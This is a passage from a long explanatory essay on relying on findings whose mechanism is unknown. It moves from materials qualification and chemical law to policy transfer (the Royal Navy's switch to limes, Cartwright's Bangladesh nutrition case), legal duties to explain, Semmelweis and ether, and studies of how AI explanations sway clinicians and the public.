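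The threshold comes from a survey of past failures in service and in tests, so it is an empirical limit with a margin, like a safe blood level of lithium. To exceed it, a manufacturer must present more evidence, and small samples alone will generally not be enough. A good service record counts only if the earlier parts were comparable in ways such as size, load and manufacture. The memorandum is guidance for new engine types and major changes, and EASA does not seem to have issued a final version.

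### What chemical-safety law asks

Strength and creep matter to the people who rely on a part. A new substance can also harm the workers who make it or people who live near a factory or waste dump, so chemical-safety law sets further requirements.

In the European Union, a regulation called REACH normally requires a company to register a substance if it makes or imports at least one tonne of it a year. The company must identify the substance and report its physical properties and its hazards to people and wildlife. REACH requires more tests at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year. In the United States, a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency at least 90 days before it starts making a new chemical commercially. The company does not have to complete a standard set of tests first, but since a 2016 reform the agency must decide whether the chemical poses an unreasonable risk. The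 agency can restrict the chemical if it lacks the information to judge.

Neither system requires anyone to explain why a substance is useful. A company could register a new superconductor without taking a side in the dispute about why cuprates superconduct. These laws may also impose few requirements on the hypothetical bracket alloy, because REACH treats an alloy as a mixture, and the metals in it are usually registered already.

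As with drugs, knowledge of causes can replace some tests. Companies can sometimes use data on a similar substance instead of testing a new one on animals. They have to justify the comparison, for instance by showing that the body breaks both down into the same products, and this is difficult when the new substance is unlike any other.

Hazard testing can also miss harms, as the history of chlorofluorocarbons shows. From about 1930, companies used these gases in refrigerators because they did not burn and were not very poisonous. Animal tests would have confirmed their low toxicity but would not have revealed that they damage the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that sunlight high in the atmosphere would break the gases apart and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. Researchers did not report the ozone hole over Antarctica until 1985, so knowledge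 of the mechanism gave about ten years' warning.

### AI-proposed materials in late 2026

It is hard to establish whether any material that AI proposed is in commercial use, because no regulator keeps a list like the FDA's register of AI medical devices, and companies often treat their formulas as trade secrets. The answer also depends on what counts as a material that AI proposed. Adjusting the proportions in an existing adhesive is much less ambitious than proposing an unknown crystal, and the adjusted adhesive is far easier to bring to market.

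AI-proposed materials are unlikely to be in commercial use yet in parts whose failure could kill people, because qualification takes so long. If an AI system had proposed a reactor alloy at the end of 2023, when the A-Lab published its disputed compounds, a 12-year qualification would finish at about the end of 2035. A new alloy may take longer, because Alloy 617 already had a record in other industries. AI could speed up the choice of alloy and perhaps the analysis of the data, but a 33,000-hour creep test would still take nearly four years.

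AI-proposed materials will probably reach the market sooner in products like Mittasch's catalyst, where a test takes hours and a failure costs little. Catalysts, coatings and battery additives are good candidates. A company can try one in a single plant or product line and stop if it performs poorly.

Research on trust in these systems has concentrated on the models and their data rather than on the materials. *Building Trustworthy AI for Materials Discovery* (Amirian, Dale and colleagues, 2025) scored 63 papers on seven qualities of the model and its data, including whether people can interpret the model and whether its predictions hold for unfamiliar materials. The median score was five out of seven. A paper could score full marks even if nobody had made a second batch of the material, and an engineer choosing metal for the bracket would still need samples from several batches and a record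 of how they age.

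## Basing public policy on an unexplained finding

Suppose an AI system studies the records of a national employment office and recommends paying unemployment benefit every ten days instead of every week. In a randomised trial in one city, people on the new schedule return to work two weeks sooner on average, but nobody knows why.

If the payment schedule were a drug, doctors might start prescribing it to people like those in the trial. A government that wants to adopt it nationally needs more than the trial result, because the rest of the country may differ from the trial city. The government also owes claimants a reason for the schedule, because they can't refuse it as a patient can refuse a drug.

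The mechanism may affect whether that reason is a good one. The trial result would be the same two weeks whether the longer gap helps people plan their search for work or leaves them without food on the eighth day, so that they take the first job on offer. Few people will object to the first, but many will object to the second.

### How the Royal Navy lost its cure for scurvy

A policy can also stop working because officials change a detail without knowing it matters, as the Royal Navy did with its cure for scurvy.

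In 1740 George Anson left England with about 1,900 men on a voyage round the world. Only about 400 returned with him, and most of the others had died of scurvy, according to Popular Science's *It took centuries (and vitamins) for doctors to finally stop scurvy*. Some captains knew long before the voyage that lemon juice helped, but the navy had no agreed remedy, and some people thought lemons did harm.

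In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind divided twelve sailors with scurvy into pairs and gave each pair a different treatment. The two who ate oranges and lemons recovered best. Vinegar and dilute sulphuric acid did little. Lind could not explain the result, and he later recommended a syrup made by heating the juice, although heating destroys much of the vitamin C.

According to Royal Museums Greenwich's *What is scurvy?*, the navy did not officially issue lemon juice until 42 years after Lind's publication. More evidence that the juice worked finally persuaded the Admiralty. In 1794 a warship sailed to India with a daily ration of two-thirds of an ounce of lemon juice for each man. A history published by the sailing ship Bark Europa reports that the crew had no serious outbreak, and that the Admiralty agreed the next year to supply the whole fleet. The navy issued 1.6 million gallons of the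 juice between 1795 and 1814, according to Mental Floss' *11 Facts About Scurvy*, and scurvy gradually disappeared from its ships.

Around 1860 the navy began to replace Mediterranean lemons with limes from British plantations in the West Indies. This gave it a secure supply, and limes also seemed likely to work better. BlueSci's *Forgotten Knowledge* explains that many people still believed acid cured scurvy and thought limes were more acidic than lemons. Lind's failed treatments with vinegar and sulphuric acid should have made them doubt that acid was the cure.

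Fresh lime juice is only about a quarter as effective as lemon juice against scurvy. By Bark Europa's figures, the old lemon ration contained about 10 milligrams of vitamin C, roughly the minimum a person needs each day. The same amount of fresh lime juice would have supplied about 2.5 milligrams, and the navy's juice had often lost some of its vitamin C through exposure to air.

For years hardly anyone noticed because, according to Secular Solstice's *Cycles Of Scurvy*, a popular retelling, steamships had shortened voyages so much that few sailors went months without fresh food. Polar explorers did, and they began to fall ill. On a British Arctic expedition in the 1890s, men aboard ship took lime juice and developed scurvy, while a party on land ate fresh bear meat, took no juice and stayed well. Some doctors concluded that tainted tinned meat caused scurvy. Another reason for the polar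 outbreaks, according to Mental Floss, is that sterilising lemon juice for long voyages destroyed its vitamin C. Both changes could have done damage, and nobody at the time could have said which was worse.

In 1907 two Norwegian researchers, Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich, found that they could produce scurvy in guinea pigs. In 1918 scientists in London compared lemon and lime juice in animals and found lime juice much weaker at preventing the disease. Chemists identified vitamin C only in 1932.

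Lemon juice had prevented scurvy for decades without anyone knowing how. But the navy could not tell whether it was safe to replace one fruit with another or fresh juice with stored juice. Knowing the mechanism would have helped, but so would testing each change. Fourteen years before anyone knew what vitamin C was, experiments on guinea pigs showed that limes were less effective. Even without an animal test, the navy could have given lemon juice to some ships on long voyages and lime juice to others.

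The employment office could easily make the same mistake. If its payroll software couldn't handle a ten-day cycle, an official might choose fourteen days instead without knowing whether the change was harmless.

### Why a policy that worked there may not work here

Even if officials copy a policy exactly, the people and institutions around it will be different. The philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright (2012), in *Will This Policy Work for You?*, argues that a randomised trial can show that a policy works somewhere, but cannot by itself show what a government needs to know, which is whether the policy will work in its own territory.

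Cartwright's argument starts from a simple equation for one person's outcome:

*Y* = *a* + *bX* + *W*

Here *Y* might be how many weeks sooner someone finds work, and *X* is 1 if that person is on the new schedule and 0 if not. *W* covers other causes that add to the result, and *a* is a starting level. The important term is *b*, the difference the policy makes to that person. It depends on what Cartwright calls supporting factors, the other conditions the policy needs to work. In an ideal trial, the difference between the two groups equals the average of *b*.

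Suppose the ten-day schedule gets people without savings back to work three weeks sooner and has no effect on anyone else. If two-thirds of claimants in the trial city have no savings, the average gain is two weeks. In a richer city where only a fifth have none, it would be 0.6 weeks, or about four days. The government could not tell from the trial's average, even though it was measured correctly, that the effect depends on savings.

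Cartwright's main example is a nutrition project in Bangladesh. In 1980 the Indian state of Tamil Nadu began a programme that weighed young children, gave extra food to those who were growing poorly, and taught mothers about nutrition. Malnutrition fell, and World Bank evaluators credited this and other nutrition programmes with half to three-quarters of the fall.

The World Bank then backed a similar project in Bangladesh, which ran from 1995 to 2002. The Bank's *Project Performance Assessment Report Bangladesh Integrated Nutrition Project* (2005) accepts the criticism that the project's planners did little to adapt the Indian design. An earlier Bank study had attributed malnutrition in Bangladesh mainly to poverty, and British aid officials had warned that planners needed to understand the problem better before starting a large project.

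Cartwright cites an assessment by Save the Children, which found after six years that malnutrition was as common in the project areas as elsewhere. Mothers in the project areas did know more about feeding children, so the teaching had partly worked.

Cartwright gives two explanations. Families often gave a child the project's food in place of the usual meal, which then went to someone else. And the project taught mothers, who often did not decide what the family ate. In rural Bangladesh men did the shopping, and in many households the husband's mother ran the kitchen. The Bank's planning document referred to mothers 35 times, but to husbands and mothers-in-law only once each.

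The same causal principle may still have held in India and Bangladesh. Cartwright suggests that teaching improves a child's diet if the child really gets extra food and if the person taught controls what the family buys, decides who eats it, and puts the child's interests first. Teaching mothers and handing out food apparently met those conditions in Tamil Nadu but often did not in Bangladesh.

The failure also had more ordinary causes. The Bank found that over two-thirds of the children who qualified for extra food did not receive it. Its evaluators showed sample growth charts to ten of the project's nutrition workers, and none could identify the chart of a child who was growing well. Better training might have helped regardless of family structure. The extra food did, however, improve the condition of the most malnourished children.

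Still, the planners could have discovered the problem with mothers-in-law in advance. Howard White, who assessed the project for the Bank, learned of it from anthropologists' writing. The planners didn't know how households shared food, and finding out would have cost far less than the project's 50 million dollars.

### Can repeated trials replace a theory?

Economists who run randomised trials respond to this problem by repeating the trial in different places. If a policy keeps working, governments have good reason to expect it to work in the next place, even if they don't know why it works. Cartwright quotes the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, who think places are usually similar enough for past results to be informative.

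Some programmes have done well under this approach. In 2015 Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and colleagues reported on six-country trials of a programme that gave very poor families livestock or another asset, along with training and temporary support. Families were generally better off a year after the programme ended. Results were weaker in Honduras, apparently because disease killed many of the chickens families had received.

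A policy that has worked in all six places that tried it could still fail in up to 39% of places, by the same arithmetic as for samples of a metal. Lowering that limit to 10% would take 29 trials, all successful. Both figures assume that researchers pick places at random, but they tend to work where officials are cooperative and a capable organisation can run the programme.

Whether a policy works can depend on which organisation runs it. In western Kenya, a trial found that hiring extra teachers on short contracts raised pupils' test scores. Tessa Bold and colleagues then tested a similar scheme across the country, with a charity running it in some schools and the government in others. Scores rose in the charity's schools but not in the government's. Repeating the trial in more districts with the same charity would not have revealed this difference, so someone had to suspect that the organisation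 mattered in order to test it.

Repeated trials can also produce conflicting results. In 2025, doctors published two large trials of beta-blockers, a type of heart drug, in patients who had survived a heart attack with fairly good heart function. One, in Spain and Italy, found no benefit, while the other, in Norway and Denmark, found a modest one. *When randomization is not enough* uses Cartwright's ideas to explain such differences: a drug may have a stable capacity to help that takes effect only under certain conditions. Chance and differences in design could also be responsible, and the trials alone can't determine the cause.

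Statisticians have methods for adjusting a result to a new population. *Transporting*, an introduction to the subject, calls this problem transportability. If an analyst knew that savings mattered, they could calculate the result for the richer city by multiplying three weeks by one-fifth. But the analyst has to know which characteristics matter and have data on them, and the trial must have included people of every relevant kind. The review *When, why and how are estimated effects transported between populations?* describes a method by Carlos Cinelli and Judea Pearl that works when only some of the mechanisms are the same in both places, but an analyst would still need to know which ones.

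Repeated trials can therefore replace some theory, especially if researchers vary the conditions they suspect are important. They could test the benefit schedule in rich and poor cities, in good and bad job markets, and in offices with different levels of staffing. They can list such conditions without knowing the mechanism, but they might leave out an important one.

### Bradford Hill on acting without an explanation

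People can also die while policymakers wait for an explanation. In the 1950s the statistician Austin Bradford Hill helped to show that smokers were far more likely to get lung cancer, although nobody could yet explain in detail how smoke caused it. In *The environment and disease*, Hill (1965) discussed how to decide whether such a link is causal. He said the decisive question for preventive medicine is whether changing something in the environment would change how often people fall ill. He added that how it does so "may call for a great deal of research".

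Hill listed nine things to consider, including the strength of the association, whether larger doses cause more disease, and whether the link is biologically plausible. He said plausibility helps but is "a feature I am convinced we cannot demand", since it depends on what biologists know at the time. He gave the example of a nineteenth-century writer who thought it ridiculous to blame typhus on the vermin found on the sick, although lice do spread the disease.

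Hill and Cartwright mostly addressed different questions. Hill asked whether an exposure was already harming a group, and the remedy was usually to remove it from that same group. Cartwright asks whether a benefit seen in one group will appear in another. A health department can tell people to stop smoking without knowing which chemicals in the smoke cause cancer. It would need to know much more to approve a new kind of cigarette as safe, just as the navy needed to know more before it switched to limes.

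Hill also thought the evidence required should depend on what the policy imposes on people. He would restrict a morning-sickness drug on fairly slight evidence, but wanted very strong evidence before making people give up a fuel or food they liked. By that standard, a government should have strong evidence before it changes when millions of unemployed people get their money.

### The duty to give reasons

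In many countries a government agency must also be able to defend its choice in court. In 1981 the US road-safety agency scrapped a rule requiring new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. It argued that carmakers would mostly install automatic belts and drivers would detach them. In *State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that the agency had acted arbitrarily, partly because it had not considered requiring airbags alone. Under that ruling, an agency must examine the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation, including a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made".

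This test does not require a mechanism. If the government adopted the ten-day schedule only in the trial city, the trial would connect the facts to the choice quite well. A national scheme would be harder to defend, because an agency must also answer serious objections, and someone would surely object that one city's result may not hold everywhere.

The Supreme Court considered a similar gap in *Ohio v. EPA* (2024). The Environmental Protection Agency had chosen pollution controls for 23 states, but other court rulings then removed about half of those states from the plan. The Supreme Court voted five to four to put the plan on hold because it found that the agency had probably not explained well enough why the same controls still made sense for the remaining states.

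### A secret formula in Houston

In the United States, people whose jobs or benefits are at stake also have a constitutional right to due process, which generally means that a government has to give them a fair chance to challenge its decision. From 2011, Houston's school district rated many teachers with a formula owned by SAS, a software company. The formula compared the progress of a teacher's pupils in standardised tests with the state average, then divided the difference by its margin of error. A result below −2 put the teacher in the lowest category. The district aimed to remove at least 85% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

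Teachers could not check their scores. SAS would not reveal its program, even to the district, which never verified the results. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores despite having more access than any teacher would. Correcting one teacher's data could change everyone else's score, so the district said it would not recalculate individual results.

In its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas allowed the teachers' due-process claim to go forward. The judge wrote that the district did not have to make SAS give up its trade secrets, but might have to stop using secret scores to dismiss people. The two sides settled that October, so the claim never went to trial (Loewus, 2017, *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers’ Union Over Value-Added Scores*).

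The case is about a formula being secret, which is easy to confuse with it being inexplicable. SAS presumably knew how its formula worked. An agency could publish every number in a neural network even if nobody could explain the network's decisions.

| | Somebody can explain it | Nobody can explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Open to those affected | A published points formula | A neural network published with its data |
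| Secret | Houston's teacher scores | A company's private neural network |

Publishing the Houston formula and its data would have met much of the teachers' objection. The court used "accuracy" to mean only that SAS had calculated a score correctly by its own method. People can check that for a neural network too, by running it again. The teachers lost on the separate question of whether the score measured good teaching. The judge held that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools" if they have some rational link to a legitimate aim.

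### May an agency use a model that no one can explain?

*Regulating by Robot* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2017) argues that US agencies can lawfully rely on opaque models. An agency would have to disclose what its model is designed to optimise, how it does so, and what information it uses. Courts usually defer to agencies on complex technical questions, and Coglianese and Lehr expect them to do the same here. A later Supreme Court decision supports this expectation. In a May 2025 case about a Utah railway, the court told judges to defer substantially to agencies' choices about how to study environmental effects.

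Their argument works best for decisions such as which restaurants to inspect. Coglianese and Lehr (2019) note that an agency generally doesn't have to explain whom it chooses to investigate, and a wrong prediction may only waste a visit. The argument is weaker for making rules because, as they acknowledge, an opaque model cannot show that one thing causes another and should therefore be regulated. A model might correctly predict that people with old cars will stay unemployed longer, but this doesn't mean that giving them new cars would help. To justify the ten-day schedule, the government would have to rely on the trial.

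Critics doubt that agencies will disclose what Coglianese and Lehr expect them to. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* points out that governments often buy AI tools from private companies, so a tool may be hard to explain and also closed to inspection. Bloch-Wehba, in *Access to Algorithms*, adds that governments frequently refuse to release information on the grounds that it is proprietary.

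*Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* tested this by sending 42 public records requests about six predictive programs to governments in 23 US states. Almost none of the replies provided meaningful transparency. One reason was excessive claims of trade secrecy. Another was that many governments had not kept adequate records of what a program was for and how well it worked. An agency without such records couldn't give the explanation that Coglianese and Lehr describe.

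Defenders of opaque models reply that the alternative is often worse. In *Assessing Automated Administration*, Coglianese and Lai argue that human officials are also prone to error and bias, sometimes with tragic results. This argument is a good reason to compare a model's decisions with those of the officials it would replace. It doesn't excuse secrecy, because a claimant can at least ask an official for reasons and appeal if the reasons are bad.

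Wareham, Romasanta and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating AI*, warn against requiring an explanation before any system is deployed, because nobody can provide one for many neural networks. They want regulators to rely more on checks after deployment. Such checks suit decisions that an agency can easily reverse, but they suit dismissals and refused benefits less well, because a person may lose a home before the agency finds the error.

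### European rules on automated decisions

European law gives individuals a stronger right to an explanation. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation may not normally let a computer alone make a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on someone. A country can allow such decisions through a law that includes safeguards. People can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

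An Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had used her data to reach the result. A complicated formula would not be enough. If Dun & Bradstreet claimed a trade secret, it had to show the information to a court or regulator, which would decide how much she could see.

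An opaque model might still meet the court's standard, because the court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how different data about them would have changed the result. An analyst can find that out by changing one entry and running the model again, without knowing how the model works. The customer would learn what had counted against her, but not whether it was a good reason to refuse her a phone.

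Some national courts have been stricter with governments. In 2018 France's Constitutional Council ruled that officials must be able to explain in detail how an algorithm reached a fully automated decision about a person. It also barred them from basing such a decision solely on a program that revises its own rules without their control. In 2020 a Dutch court stopped the government from using SyRI, a system that searched personal data for signs of benefit fraud, because outsiders could not adequately check how it worked.

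The EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation when they are seriously affected by a decision that relies on certain high-risk systems. They can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Hardly anyone has tested this right, because the Act's main rules for those systems do not apply yet.

All these European rights concern decisions about particular people. A claimant could use them if a program cut her benefit, but probably not if parliament changed the payment schedule for everyone. In that case, she would have to rely on members of parliament to ask why the new schedule works, and whether it works by leaving people short of food.

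## Telling clinicians, patients and the public what is not known

If the kidney molecule reaches the market, doctors will have to tell patients enough to decide about it, without being able to say why it works. The leaflet might read:

- Take one tablet every morning and have a blood test every three months.
- In a trial of 2,000 people, those who took the tablets lost kidney function about half as fast as those who took a placebo. We can't say how much you will benefit.
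- Nobody over 75 took part, so we don't know whether the tablets are safe or useful at that age.
- Nobody knows how the tablets work. Doctors may be slow to recognise an unexpected side effect, so report anything unusual.

A patient who is told that nobody knows how a treatment works could easily think that nobody knows whether it works. It helps to give the trial result alongside that statement and to say what the patient should do about what is not known.

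Doctors need more detail, such as which other drugs the trial patients were taking and which harms the trial was too small to rule out. *What do medical students actually need to know about artificial intelligence?*, a 2020 article, compares AI with an MRI scanner. A doctor can use the scanner without knowing the physics, but must know when to use it, how to interpret the result and how to explain it to others. A doctor could explain the evidence for the kidney molecule, but not how the molecule works.

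### What consent rules require

The rules on informed consent mostly concern risks and choices. In *Montgomery* (2015), the UK Supreme Court considered the case of a woman with diabetes whose obstetrician had not warned her of a 9% to 10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. They did, and the baby suffered brain damage. The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant, or if the doctor knows or ought to know that this patient probably would.

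That test does not mention mechanisms, but it could still require a doctor to say that nobody knows how the kidney molecule works, if not knowing leaves a doubt about safety that a reasonable patient would care about.

For drug trials in the United States, FDA rules require researchers to tell participants the trial's purpose, procedures, foreseeable risks, expected benefits and alternatives. Where appropriate, researchers must also warn that the treatment may carry risks that nobody can currently foresee, which is a suitable warning for a drug whose mechanism is unknown.

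Some ethicists ask for more. *The Future Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* argues that doctors must be able to trust the source of the evidence, including the reasoning behind it. A good trial of the kidney molecule would meet that condition.

### Handwashing in Vienna

Doctors may not want to use an unexplained treatment even if the rules allow it. The best-known example of doctors rejecting something that worked is their resistance to Ignaz Semmelweis's campaign for handwashing, though the lack of a theory may not fully explain it.

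In the 1840s Vienna's General Hospital had two maternity clinics. Doctors and medical students, who also dissected corpses, worked in the First Clinic, and midwives worked in the Second. Which clinic a woman went to depended largely on the day she arrived, so the two groups of patients were similar, but far more women died of childbed fever in the First Clinic. Semmelweis, a doctor there, began by copying the midwives. He had women give birth lying on their sides only because the midwives did, according to *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis and His Times*, but the death rate stayed the same.

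In 1847 a colleague of Semmelweis died after a student accidentally cut the colleague's finger during an autopsy. His body showed the same damage as the bodies of mothers who had died of childbed fever. Semmelweis concluded that doctors were carrying "cadaveric matter" on their hands and had them wash in a chlorine solution before they entered the clinic.

Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson (2025) re-examined Semmelweis's figures in *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis*. The First Clinic's reported death rate was 5.6% in the five months before handwashing began. But the table gives 912 births for February, although the other months had about 300 each. The correct number is probably 312, which would make the five-month rate 7.8%. The death rate fell to 3.04% in the next seven months and to 1.27% in 1848, about the same as the midwives' 1.33%.

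Most senior doctors in Europe were unconvinced by Semmelweis. Levy, a professor in Copenhagen, argued that the small amount of matter under a doctor's fingernails could not kill a patient, and that the fall in deaths was a statistical fluctuation. Semmelweis's superior, Professor Klein, also attributed the fall to natural variation.

That view of the early figures had some basis. If the deaths had been independent, chance would produce a fall from 5.6% to 3.04% less than once in 10,000 times. But childbed fever came in outbreaks, and the monthly death rate in 1841 had ranged from 0.74% to 22.55%, so a few good months were weaker evidence than this calculation implies. The rate of 1.27% for the whole of 1848 would have been much harder to dismiss, but Semmelweis did not publish it until 1861.

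Poor publication explains part of the resistance to Semmelweis's findings. A supporter announced the early results in late 1847, just after a bad autumn. Doctors had examined a woman with an infected tumour and then gone on to other patients without washing, so Semmelweis made them wash between patients as well. According to *Ignaz Semmelweis*, his friends' accounts left out that living patients could also pass on the disease, which gave opponents an excuse to ignore him.

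The finding was also insulting, because to accept it, doctors had to admit that they had caused the deaths of thousands of women and that midwives were safer.

Lynøe and colleagues think Semmelweis might have succeeded if he had presented handwashing as a "black box procedure", with figures for what doctors did and how many women died, but no theory. Some evidence supports this. By their account, many doctors who rejected the theory took up the washing. *Prophylaxis of Epidemic of Puerperal Fever*, a notice printed in January 1852, described his evidence as "overwhelming testimony". Semmelweis had offered a mechanism, and it was one of the things his colleagues objected to, so the case does not show that a missing mechanism blocks adoption.

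Leaving out the theory would have had drawbacks, though. Washing between patients came from the idea that doctors carried something harmful on their hands. People may also neglect a tedious routine if they see no reason for it. Semmelweis's successor rejected the theory but officially kept the washing, and deaths in the First Clinic rose to 9.1% in 1854. Semmelweis suspected that the students had stopped bothering to wash, although he was not a neutral observer.

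### Why surgeons accepted ether so quickly

On 16 October 1846, the dentist William Morton gave ether to a patient in Boston while a surgeon removed a growth from the man's neck. Surgeons in London were using ether before the end of the year. Nobody could say how it worked, and some doctors objected to it, particularly in childbirth, but its use spread within months.

Surgeons could see the effect of ether within minutes, and it made them look better. Patients normally screamed and struggled, so one quiet operation was persuasive without a comparison group. Handwashing made obstetricians look worse, and no doctor could see it prevent a death. At a death rate of 7.8%, a doctor who attended 20 births had about a one in five chance of seeing no deaths, even without washing.

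But surgeons could not learn about slower or rarer harms from seeing the benefit. Lynøe and colleagues note that after 1846 surgeons operated more often and mortality rose. Many doctors adopted chloroform as an alternative to ether in late 1847. In January 1848 it killed Hannah Greener, a 15-year-old girl, during a toenail removal.

The kidney molecule is more like handwashing than ether, because patients can't feel their kidneys failing more slowly. Doctors would have to rely on trial figures, so a clear and complete report of the trial would probably do more to get the molecule adopted than a theory of how it works.

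### What people say they want

Several studies have asked the public directly whether they want explanations, mostly for decisions made by AI. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, report on two citizens' juries held in Manchester and Coventry. Each had 18 members, who spent five days hearing experts and discussing the question. They then chose between three systems in four situations:

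| | Less accurate than a human expert, full explanation | As accurate as an expert, partial explanation | More accurate than an expert, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donor kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Selecting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Dealing with criminal offenders | 15 | 13 | 8 |

One group in Coventry said of the kidney decision, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". For jobs and criminal justice, jurors wanted reasons that people could use to improve their chances or that would expose bias. The witnesses may partly explain this difference, because the medical sessions included a patient waiting for a kidney, while the others heard from people who would use the systems, such as recruiters. The organisers also chose the accuracy levels to make the choice clear, and real systems may not force that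 choice.

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated explanations as more important when the stakes were high or when the AI was sharing out something scarce, such as vaccines. But when they had to give up accuracy to get an explanation, they favoured accuracy, and slightly more so in those same cases. The preference was modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is surprising because one end of the scale was an AI that was fully explainable but "not at all accurate", and would therefore be useless.

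The wording of the question strongly affects the answers. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, a 2026 article, cites a survey of dermatology patients that inferred how much each feature of an AI system mattered to their choices. Explainability received a weight of 26.6% and accuracy 20.6%, whereas the juries ranked accuracy higher. Such weights depend on how widely a survey varies each feature, so accuracy can look unimportant if the systems being compared differ little in accuracy.

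None of these answers shows what people would do, because moving a slider on a survey is different from deciding whether to follow a doctor's recommendation when your kidney is failing. Nussberger and colleagues say that they measured attitudes, not actual choices, and they cite an experiment in which people avoided an opaque program for recommending jokes even though they knew it outperformed humans. But patients who tell a survey that they want explanations still accept anaesthetics and lithium.

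People may also misjudge how much explanation they already get. *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) describes five experiments with 2,699 participants. In one, people rated how well they understood the way a dermatologist, or an algorithm, checks scans for skin cancer, then wrote out the process and rated themselves again. Boston University's *Understanding and utilizing algorithmic-based healthcare services* (2020) reports that the ratings fell significantly for the dermatologist but not for the algorithm, so people had overestimated how well they understood what the dermatologist does.

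The same researchers also tested people's behaviour using Google advertisements for a skin-cancer app. One version said only that the algorithm checks whether moles are cancerous. The other added that it compares their shape, size and colour with those of cancerous moles. People clicked on the first version 3.3% of the times it appeared and on the second 6.4%. Clicking on an advertisement involves no commitment, but the added explanation nearly doubled the response, though it gave no information about how often the app is right.

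### Explanations that persuade when they are wrong

If a short explanation can persuade people, a wrong one might too. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested this with 623 members of the public, who judged whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 images with an AI's diagnosis, which was correct for ten. Some participants also received an explanation written by a language model.

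With only the AI's verdict, people's accuracy rose by 8.6 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 14.6 when it was wrong. With a written explanation, it rose by 13.4 points and fell by 21.1. The explanation therefore helped on average, and by this arithmetic it would do so for any AI that is right more than about 58% of the time. But it did so by making people follow the AI more, not by helping them spot its mistakes. Across all the groups, accuracy with AI was 75.8%, whereas copying the AI every time would have given 83%.

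Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that written explanations made people more confident in their wrong answers, and that people found vague explanations more convincing.

The 153 primary care doctors in the study had the harder task of naming the disease in a photograph. Wrong explanations did not mislead them in the same way, and they did best when they saw only the AI's prediction. But Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* notes that doctors deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own, especially if it came with a written explanation. The explanations came from GPT-4V, a 2023 model, and newer models might write more accurate or more persuasive ones.

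An AI assistant that cites its sources can still mislead doctors. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 dermatology doctors an assistant that cites medical literature, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the AI, and in only 8 of 23 if one did. The numbers of cases are small, and the questions with misleading citations may have been harder.

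Other studies are more favourable to explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with an AI's prediction and 82.7% when it also gave reasons, although 20 of them did worse with the reasons. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, found that explanations improved clinicians' decisions in 23 of 34 studies. Only six studies measured safety, and two found that explanations made it worse.

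All these explanations concern a model's answer about one image or question, not how a drug works. But they suggest that an explanation helps most when the reader knows enough to check it, and a patient can't check an explanation involving proteins in an artery wall.

### When the reason given is false

From the 1990s, drug companies' advertisements blamed depression on a "chemical imbalance", usually a shortage of serotonin, which antidepressants were supposed to correct. In 2022 Joanna Moncrieff and colleagues reviewed the research and found no consistent evidence that low serotonin causes depression. Other psychiatrists disputed parts of the review, though many had already given up the simple version of the theory. Whether antidepressants help is a separate question, which trials can answer. But patients who took them because of this explanation had reason to feel misled, and some might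 wrongly conclude that the drugs can't work.

In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) warn that researchers, too, may believe they understand more than they do if they trust AI tools. If a language model wrote a fluent account of how the kidney molecule relaxes an artery, a researcher might feel that the question was settled and never measure the artery. Messeri and Crockett call this an illusion of explanatory depth. They also describe an illusion of exploratory breadth, in which scientists think they are considering every hypothesis but consider only those that AI tools can test, and an illusion of objectivity, in which scientists think an AI tool has no point of view, although it reflects its developers and its training data.

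Their paper presents an argument, not an experiment, so it doesn't show how often this happens. The studies of skin diagnosis make the first illusion plausible, at least for people outside their own field.

The FDA's rules keep untested mechanisms off the label, but a doctor can still mention one to a patient who asks. The doctor could say that the drug may relax a small artery, that nobody has tested this, and that the evidence for taking it comes from the trial. If the artery theory later turned out to be wrong, the patient would have no reason to stop taking the tablets.

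## Monitoring after adoption and deciding when to look for the mechanism

A patient's report of something unusual about the kidney tablets helps only if somebody collects it and compares it with others. In its approval notice for iberdomide, a new drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, the FDA (2026) asks doctors to report any suspected serious harm to MedWatch, its reporting system. Doctors don't have to prove that the drug caused the harm or explain how it did.

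Reports cannot show how common a harm is, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported. For that, researchers need a registry, a list of users whose health they follow and compare with that of similar people who don't use the drug. Other products need equivalent methods:

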